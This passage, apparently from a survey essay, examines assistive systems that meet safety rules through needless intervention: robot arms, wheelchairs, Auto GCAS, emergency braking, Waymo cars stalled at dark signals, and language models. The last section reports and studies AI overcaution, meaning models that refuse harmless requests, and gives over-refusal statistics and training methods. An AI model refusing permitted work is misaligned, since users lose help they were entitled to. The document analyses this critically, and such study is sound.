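The feeding study used a harder task, in which each participant had to position a fork above one of three bites of food with a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six movements at a time. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 people, who tried direct control, blending, the new assistant and full autonomy. The new assistant had a significantly higher success rate than direct control or blending and was faster than both. Eight people never had to switch joystick modes with it.

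People felt less in control with every increase in autonomy, but this time they ranked the new assistant above blending. Blending helped for only 31% of the time, because it usually couldn't identify the goal with enough confidence. It took 29 seconds on average to start helping, and by then the person had already done the hard part, turning the fork to point downwards. Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

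People may accept less control when a task is difficult enough. The complaints were about unwanted movement, and neither study suggests that the assistant held people back by stopping.

### Measuring what the person can still do

A designer who can't list the goals can instead reward the assistant for preserving the person's influence over what happens next. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures this influence as the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions $A$ and the later state $S'$:

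$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of $\log_2 n$. Mutual information is therefore how much knowing the person's action reduces the uncertainty about where they end up. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions, so it measures what they could do rather than what they usually do.

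Suppose a person on an open grid can push in four directions. If the assistant leaves every push alone, four equally likely pushes lead to four different squares. Knowing the push reduces the uncertainty about the next square from 2 bits to 0, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant cancels every push, the person stays on the same square, so knowing the push gives no information about the next square and empowerment is 0, the lowest possible value. The parked car, which tied with safe driving under a rule against collisions, therefore scores lowest under empowerment.

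| What the assistant does | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|
| Leaves every push alone | 2 bits |
| Swaps left and right | 2 bits |
| Blocks forward pushes only | 2 bits |
| Blocks forward and backward pushes | 1.58 bits |
| Replaces half of the pushes with a random one | 0.45 bits |
| Cancels every push | 0 bits |

The second row is a serious counterexample. The assistant swaps left and right, so a rider who steers left to avoid a wall on the right drives into it. The score is still perfect because the four pushes lead to four different squares. All 24 ways of matching four pushes to four directions score 2 bits, because empowerment rewards an assistant for responding differently to each input, whether or not it responds as the person expects.

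Blocking only the forward push also doesn't reduce the number of possible outcomes, because staying put replaces moving forward as the fourth. Looking further ahead makes no difference, since after three pushes the person can reach 16 squares with or without the block. But if the person also has a command for waiting, free movement gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, and blocking forward reduces this to 2.

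Schaff and Walter's penalty on corrections would break both ties. Turning a push to the left into an equal push to the right takes twice as large a correction as stopping.

Another remedy is to change the measure. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) define power as people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, allowing for their limited rationality. They suggest that increasing it may be a safer objective for AI agents than maximising utility directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related measure that can include what people know about the machine's behaviour. Such a measure should give the swapped controls a low score as long as the rider doesn't know about the swap. Unlike the original definition of empowerment, it requires a model of what people know and how they act.

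### Assistance via empowerment, and the return of the hover

Du and colleagues add empowerment to an ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

In the grid experiment, this freed the trapped person in every trial without a list of goals. The person needed an average of 4.8 steps from the centre, compared with 2.6 when the assistant chose correctly between two listed goals. Empowerment was therefore better than goal inference except when the list was short and correct.

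For Lunar Lander, calculating empowerment took too long, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. From each state, their program simulated 10 short flights with random actions and measured how much the final positions varied. The copilot's reward also depended on landing at the right place, although the copilot couldn't see where that was.

Twenty people flew 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. They succeeded in 33% of episodes with the term and 17% without it. Participants said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. In their comments, they described more stability but less control over the side thrusters.

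The best weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ was 0.001. When Du and colleagues set it too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which prevented landing. The stationary solution thus recurred under an objective that should have made it the worst option.

The substitute measure probably explains this. As Du and colleagues describe it, the simulated flights measure where the spacecraft could go from its current position, but not whether the copilot would let the pilot take it there. A hovering spacecraft has open space around it, so it can score well even while the copilot overrides every command. In the four-direction example, the cancelled input scored 0 only because the calculation included the assistant's response.

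### Counting the assistant's response

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, include that response. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between the person's actual actions and later states, while the person and the assistant act together:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The later state $s^+$ comes from a random number of steps ahead. To estimate the information, they use *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to pick out the state that really followed from among states that followed at other times. One set of scores uses the person's action and another does not. The assistant's reward is the difference between them, which estimates

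$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}.$$

In the four-direction example, knowing the push raises the probability of the correct square from 1/4 to 1, which gives a reward of 2 bits. If the assistant cancels every push, the probability is 1 whether or not the push is known, so the reward is 0.

Measuring actual behaviour has a drawback on a straight road. If the driver always pushes forward there, the action is known in advance, so it carries no information. Driving and standing still both earn 0, and the assistant has no reason to let the car move unless the driver will have a real choice later, such as at a junction.

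Myers and colleagues tested their method with simulated people. On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, it did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With more blocks, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new method did significantly better than Du and colleagues'. They also ran tests in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a program that imitates human players prepared dishes and the assistant carried things around. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, random movement 69, an assistant that inferred the cook's reward 39, and Du and colleagues' method 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new method's lead over random movement was much smaller (8.4 to 6.0).

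They also prove a link to the person's own reward. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over many possible goals and $\beta$ describes how consistently they choose good actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least some reward. But the proof assumes that the person chooses actions with the assistant's behaviour already taken into account. A person with swapped controls would know about the swap and steer accordingly, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

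A more basic difficulty is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with such goals. In their example, a family decides to have a child, which will limit their choice of holidays, but an assistant should not try to prevent the birth. The same problem arises with vehicles on a smaller scale. On the open grid, a person in the middle has 2 bits of empowerment over one step, while a person in a corner has 1.58 because two of the four pushes run into walls. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore discourage the rider from parking in the corner.

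### Programmers and bystanders

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. A programmer's choices when typing routine code are predictable and carry little information about how the program will turn out. The method therefore trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in human-written code, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation that passes a predictability threshold.

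In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. These results are encouraging, but they only weakly test whether the objective prevents needless stopping, because a programmer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, unlike a driver whose car cancels the pedals.

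An assistant can also increase one person's freedom by keeping someone else from moving. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

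| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, and it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing stopped the bystander from interfering with the user's goal. The empowerment-based assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

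Rewarding an assistant for the user's empowerment can also lead it to block a bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the combined empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The people in these experiments were all programs that planned their routes and did not adapt to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real bystanders would get stuck.

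### Counting what the person learns

An assistant can help a person reach every goal and still leave them worse at driving without it. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, therefore include the person's learning in the objective. They estimate how much a person could learn in a state $s$ from the difference that help makes there:

$$\phi(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{with help from } s] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{without help from } s]$$

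If the person does equally well with and without help, the state is either too easy or too hard, and $\phi$ is low. The planner considers several short paths and takes the first action of the one with the highest score,

$$w_1 \cdot (\text{average } \phi \text{ along the path}) + w_2 \cdot (\text{task reward}),$$

with both weights at 0.5. In the basic algorithm, the assistant also reduces its share of control where $\phi$ is high, so that people can connect what happens with their own inputs.

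Srivastava and colleagues tested this on two driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, with 30 people in each. In each task, one group practised with the new method, one alone, and one with a blending assistant that had 80% of the control. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

In the racing task, the new method improved people's unassisted lap times about five times as much as blending did. Practising alone improved lap times even more, but the new method led to smoother driving that was closer to an expert's. People who used it also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone.

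In the parallel-parking task, people who had used the new method improved more than the other two groups, but the advantage was clear mainly at a starting angle they had not seen before. During practice, they had fewer collisions than people who practised alone but more than people with blending. The gains over blending were large partly because blending left people with only 20% of the control, which gave them little chance to practise. Each experiment lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether the method prevents a gradual loss of skill.

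The learning term alone doesn't keep the vehicle moving. It averages $\phi$ along the path, so a car could score well by waiting just before a difficult bend, where $\phi$ is high. In the racing task, the other half of the score discouraged this by rewarding speed.

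## Requirements and tests against needless intervention in real vehicles

Makers of aircraft and cars can also write a requirement against needless intervention, then test whether the vehicle meets it. This excludes such intervention without including it in an objective.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and flies it away. In many crashes of this kind, nothing is wrong with the aircraft, but the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from hard manoeuvring. According to Fabara (2012), the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the system has to fly the aircraft.

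The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions of the system, ranks three requirements:

1. Do no harm. If the system can't verify its reading of the aircraft's attitude, for example, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The F-16 system uses the same order, with crash prevention last, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes when switched on, but annoys half the pilots into switching it off, while another prevents 90% and every pilot leaves it on. Across all pilots, the first prevents 49% of crashes and the second 90%. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is one of the dangers the system is supposed to remove.

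The second requirement excludes a system that avoids the ground by refusing every descent, the aerial version of the parked car. It has to be a condition that a design passes or fails, so that engineers can pick the passing design that prevents the most crashes. If they took the ranking to mean that interference should be as rare as possible, regardless of how many crashes that allowed, they would have to choose a system that never does anything. Such a system meets the first two requirements, while any real one will occasionally act without need. Tan and colleagues' limit on interventions works in the same way as the pass-or-fail condition.

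### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS has a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. When a collision becomes highly likely, the controller rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

A simplified, invented example shows how long the system can wait. An aircraft flies at speed $v$ in a dive at angle $\gamma$, and the pull-up bends its path into a circular arc with acceleration $a$. The height it loses on the way out is

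$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1 - \cos\gamma).$$

At 250 metres per second in a 30° dive, an aircraft loses 209 metres of height during a pull-up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It descends 125 metres every second before the pull-up, so a one-second roll first brings the total to 334 metres. If the dive starts 1,000 metres above flat ground, the aircraft would hit the ground in 8 seconds, and the system can leave the pilot alone for the first 5.3 seconds.

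A pilot who means to pull out of the dive at 500 metres never notices the system. With two more seconds of margin, the recovery starts at 584 metres and interrupts that pilot on every such dive. Extra margin protects against errors in the map or the prediction, but beyond a certain point it causes needless recoveries.

Fighters climb so well that a single escape manoeuvre can be enough. Slower aircraft climb poorly but turn quickly, so their versions of the system can also choose a climbing turn to the left or right. Extra escape routes let the system wait longer, because it has to act only when the last one is about to close. In a valley, an aircraft that can still turn away can keep flying towards a ridge past the last point from which a climb alone would clear it.

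Drivers in the racing simulator liked this last-resort design less than a smoother filter. It probably suits a fighter jet better than a racing car, because pilots seldom get close enough to the ground to trigger it.

### Measuring nuisances in flight

Engineers tested the system for interference as well as protection. In 1998, a team from the US Air Force, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Swedish air force made more than 350 test manoeuvres over 29 flights with an early version, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. One of their two main aims was to find situations in which the system might interfere with normal tactical flying.

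An engineer has to define a nuisance before testing for one. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing criteria for nuisances with a pilot-activated recovery system. This makes sense because the moment pilots choose to trigger a recovery is evidence of how long they are comfortable waiting. An automatic recovery that starts earlier would interrupt someone who still felt in control.

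The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the page is undated and the total may have risen. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no ground collision accidents in the more than eight years after installation. At the 1992 to 2004 rate, there would have been about 21 in eight years. This comparison is rough because the fleet and its missions have changed, but those changes do not easily explain the individual saves. Neither figure measures how often the system intervened needlessly. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an estimate that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over that fleet's service life.

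### Two false-activation tests for cars

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. The US rule for it is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. Most of its tests check that a car avoids hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy. In one, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h and must avoid touching it without the driver's help.

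A car that braked hard for anything ahead of it would pass all of those tests, so the standard adds two in which it must not brake. Testers run both in daylight with the car travelling at 80 km/h, with and without some braking by the driver.

- A steel plate lies flat on the road, of the kind that covers a trench during roadworks. It measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick.
- Two stationary dummy vehicles stand side by side, 4.5 metres apart, and the car drives between them.

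The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

The plate test should detect a system that mistakes any large piece of metal for a stopped car. The gap test should detect one that brakes for vehicles beside its path, but it leaves a car 1.8 metres wide about 1.35 metres on each side, far more than many streets with parked cars do.

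The test conditions leave out much of what causes errors in these systems. The road is straight, dry and clear of debris, with no bridge or sign overhead, and apart from the test objects nothing stands within 7.4 metres of the car's path. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026) reports that truckers who complained to regulators about false braking blamed guardrails on curves and the shadows of overpasses, neither of which occurs in the tests. The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but cars drive under the same overpasses.

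A limit on peak braking also allows some needless slowing, because it doesn't restrict how much speed the car loses. At 80 km/h the approach begins 111 metres from the plate, and a car braking at 0.24 g needs only 105 metres to stop. A car that warned its driver at the start of the approach and then braked at that rate could stop or nearly stop in front of the plate without exceeding the limit, though few emergency systems would brake so early and so gently.

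The tests can also miss rare errors. A car that wrongly brakes for one plate in fifty has a 90% chance of completing five runs without a fault.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the tests as a baseline that was "by no means comprehensive" when it issued the rule in 2024. Volkswagen wanted them dropped because it saw no comparable situation on real roads. NHTSA kept them because it had seen cars brake falsely in both test situations, but it rejected a proposed third test at a railway crossing. Beyond these tests, it relies on manufacturers' own interest in avoiding false braking and on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

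Pilots can switch off a ground-collision system they dislike, which gives its designers a reason to avoid needless interventions. Drivers will mostly not have that option, because the standard forbids a control that turns emergency braking off, with exceptions for police vehicles and for situations such as towing. The system must also return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car. These rules make sense because a system that is off can't prevent crashes, but they make the false-activation tests more important, since most drivers can't turn off a system that brakes needlessly.

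Stricter collision tests may make false braking more common. In one required test, a car travels at 80 km/h as little as 12 metres, or about half a second, behind another car, which then brakes. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian warned that systems tuned for this test could brake too early in ordinary traffic. Honda expected the tests with pedestrians in the dark to lead to excessive false activations, because its cameras reach their limits in those conditions. NHTSA answered that some cars already passed the 12-metre test, that sensors other than Honda's worked better in the dark, and that manufacturers "must determine what is a false positive and what is an actual positive". The standard therefore lets each manufacturer decide whether a stop was needless, except at a steel plate and between two parked cars.

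### Complaints and the proposed delay

Drivers report unneeded braking. Automotive Fleet describes an NHTSA investigation that covered about 400,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after owners complained that their cars braked for objects that weren't there. Some Honda and Mazda owners made similar complaints. Another investigation, open since May 2023, concerns certain Freightliner trucks. Land Line reports 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, including some in which the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, a clear example of a trivial solution.

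Complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Many drivers never report a false activation, and some of those who do may not have noticed a real hazard. Calculating a useful rate would require the distance driven and a record of what was in front of the vehicle each time it braked.

As of early December 2026, the standard is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. The car industry's trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the date to September 2031. The press release calls this an extension, but the agency must still take comments and issue a final decision.

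The stated reason for the delay is mainly that cars brake too little. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which could lead it to add false-activation tests. Safety campaigners oppose the delay, and one group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) considers it unnecessary and dangerous. The 2024 rule was supposed to save at least 360 lives a year, so waiting two more years loses some of that benefit even if it leads to fewer phantom stops.

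### Doorways and tables

A car passes the gap test by driving between two vehicles with more than a metre to spare on each side. Wheelchair riders have to get much closer to things than that, often on purpose. The measurements below are invented but realistic.

A wheelchair 65 centimetres wide has 7.5 centimetres of clearance on each side when centred in an 80-centimetre doorway, so an assistant that requires 10 centimetres on every side won't let it through. The designer can fix this by limiting only motion towards an obstacle, which lets the chair pass close to the door frame while moving parallel to it. But a rider with unsteady hands doesn't drive quite parallel. A heading error of 5° moves the chair almost 9 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels, which is more than the clearance. An assistant that can only stop the chair will repeatedly halt this rider at the frame, while one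 that steers can correct the error and take the rider through.

When a rider wants to eat at a table, an assistant that treats the table as an obstacle and steers round it takes them to the wrong place. Stopping 30 centimetres short is no better, because the rider still can't reach the plate.

Instead of stopping at a fixed distance, the assistant can let the chair approach as fast as it could still stop in time. If the assistant takes $t$ seconds to react and the chair brakes at $b$, the highest safe speed $v$ at a distance $d$ satisfies

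$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} = d.$$

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the chair may move at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 30 centimetres from the table, 0.18 at 5 centimetres and 0.06 at 1 centimetre. The rider reaches the table slowly and touches it gently, if at all. The same rule would let the chair creep to within a centimetre of the edge of a stage, so the assistant has to tell a drop from a table and keep a larger margin at the drop.

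The results of a trial comparing wheelchair assistants that stop with ones that steer depend heavily on the course. Riders will probably do better with steering if they only go through doorways, but a slow stop will work better if they only pull up to tables. A fair trial would include doorways, tables and a drop where the chair has to refuse to go forward. It would also set a time limit and count abandoned attempts.

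### Driverless cars that waited at dark traffic lights

A driverless taxi has no driver to overrule, but if it stops unnecessarily, it delays its passenger and the traffic behind it. Stopping and requesting help is still a common fallback when the software's confidence is low, and it seems safe as long as only one car does it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

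During power outages in San Francisco, Waymo cars stood in intersections with their hazard lights on. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text from the mayor to Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m.

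At the later hearing, Waymo disclosed that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help cars across its fleet, which then had more than 2,500 vehicles. Suppose each request takes one minute, so the team can answer 70 a minute. At 65 requests a minute, nearly every car gets a quick answer. At 75, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait more than two minutes. These request rates are invented, but they show how a small rise in demand can leave cars waiting long enough to block a junction. The stopped cars can then block others. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

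The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the waiting cars could have continued safely, which would make their stops trivial. Some may have faced junctions that were too chaotic to cross. Even those cars had a better option than stopping in the middle, since most of the fleet pulled over and parked.

CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and cut the cars off from their base, while Waymo's post mentions only the backlog. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued at the time of the hearing that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would be safer. But Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted rules requiring backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during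 crises* (2026). More staff would shorten the queue but can't help a car that has lost its connection, whereas a car that can leave the junction by itself is protected against both failures.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It would also revise its emergency procedures and its training for fire and police crews.

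Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars behave during major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Such a rule would make some stops a safety violation, so a car could no longer satisfy its safety requirements by stopping wherever it happened to be.

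## Language models that meet a safety rule by refusing

If a developer trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, only to avoid harmful answers, the model can satisfy that rule by replying to every request with "I can't help with that." It then refuses to give a soup recipe as well as instructions for building a bomb. The refusal cancels the person's request much as the assistant in the parked car cancels the driver's push.

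Some requests deserve a refusal, just as the wheelchair had to stop at the edge of the stage. Needless refusals tend to do less damage than needless stops, because the user can usually see that the chatbot has refused and can reword the question or try another chatbot, while a wheelchair rider stuck in a doorway can't switch to another chair.

The parallel also fails because a driver still has a working car when the driving assistant adds nothing, while a user has no answer when a language model adds nothing. This makes the designer's job harder. The designer can't tell the model to leave the user's input alone unless it is dangerous, and has to define a good answer instead.

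### Helpfulness as the objective and harm as the constraint

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the chatbot's reward. If people give only one overall preference, they have to decide for themselves whether a safe refusal is better than a useful but risky answer.

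Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked for two separate rankings. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. They trained one model to predict helpfulness, $R$, and another to predict harm, $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model then learns to solve a constrained Markov decision process:

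$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the answer, $\theta$ denotes the language model's parameters, and a larger $d$ makes the constraint stricter. A model that refuses every request meets the constraint but scores badly on helpfulness.

Schaff and Walter also put safety in the constraint, but their assistant doesn't know where the driver is going, so its objective is to make the smallest corrections. A written request usually states what the person wants, so Dai and colleagues could score how well an answer provides it. Their helpfulness score avoids one weakness of penalizing corrections, which is that canceling a gentle push adds only a small penalty. The score depends on the answer's quality rather than on how forcefully the user asks, at least if the people ranking the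 answers judge them that way.

The limit on harm applies to an average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a harm score of −1 and the tenth scores 8, the average is −0.1, and the model passes with $d = 0$. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit every answer separately, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The training uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on harm, as Schaff and Walter's method does. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable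 weight. Many of the test prompts came from categories of harm or from deliberate attacks, so the results are weak evidence about whether the model refuses needlessly.

Later work has mostly strengthened the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the finished model is to meet its limit, and develops a version with stricter constraints. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to conversations of any length and proves that the training converges. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model version run during training to meet the harm limits. A model that refuses everything would presumably meet even this requirement, so the helpfulness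 score is still needed to rule it out.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses it has probably reacted to the wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace such mistakes to safety training that pairs harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to refuse requests that contain phrases from the harmful ones, even harmless phrases.

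Researchers measure needless refusal, often called *over-refusal*, by collecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many the model declines. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates 18 types of such requests for training, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech, crimes in fiction and questions about history. A separate model removes any prompt that turns out to be harmful. A second check removes prompts for which the model in training never gave an acceptable answer, so the collection may lack the requests that the model refuses most consistently.

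Testing a model only on ordinary questions can fail to reveal that it refuses harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examines defences against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. With two of the defences, models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

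*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on another such set, OR-Bench. Individual models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless requests. Llama-3-8B declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Models that refused more harmless requests were no less likely to comply with harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03), so a developer can't assume a model is safe because it refuses often.

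That result comes from comparing models with different training. Making a single model more cautious can still increase both kinds of refusal, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates. Anthropic tested four models in seven languages, with and without the standing instructions that its consumer website, claude.ai, gives them.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: without / with instructions | Harmless requests refused: without / with instructions |
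|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The tradeoff looks good for Fable 5.1. Its rate of harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to one in 200, while it refused about one harmless request in 300.

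These rates are not comparable with those from OR-Bench because Anthropic wrote its own prompts. Low refusal rates on text also don't carry over to every kind of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

A model's refusal rate on harmless requests is useful only alongside a test on harmful ones, because a model that answers everything would score a perfect 0%. Evasive answers also count as successes if the grader checks only for refusals.

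### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this can fail in both directions. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began by asking plainly how to light the compound, although the information was the same.

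OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, *safe completions*, which judges the answer. The reward is a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A model can raise $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting useful alternatives.

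Invented scores for a borderline request show what the product favours.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General guidance without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Refusing everything without explanation gets no reward, which rules out the simplest trivial solution. But a bare refusal gets the same score as a dangerous answer. Credit for indirect helpfulness makes a well-explained refusal score higher than either. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible within the safety policy, but because the reward is a product, extra helpfulness can make up for a small violation, as the last row shows. A strict constraint would forbid this.

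To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained to give safe completions was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful for harmless and unclear requests. For malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4.

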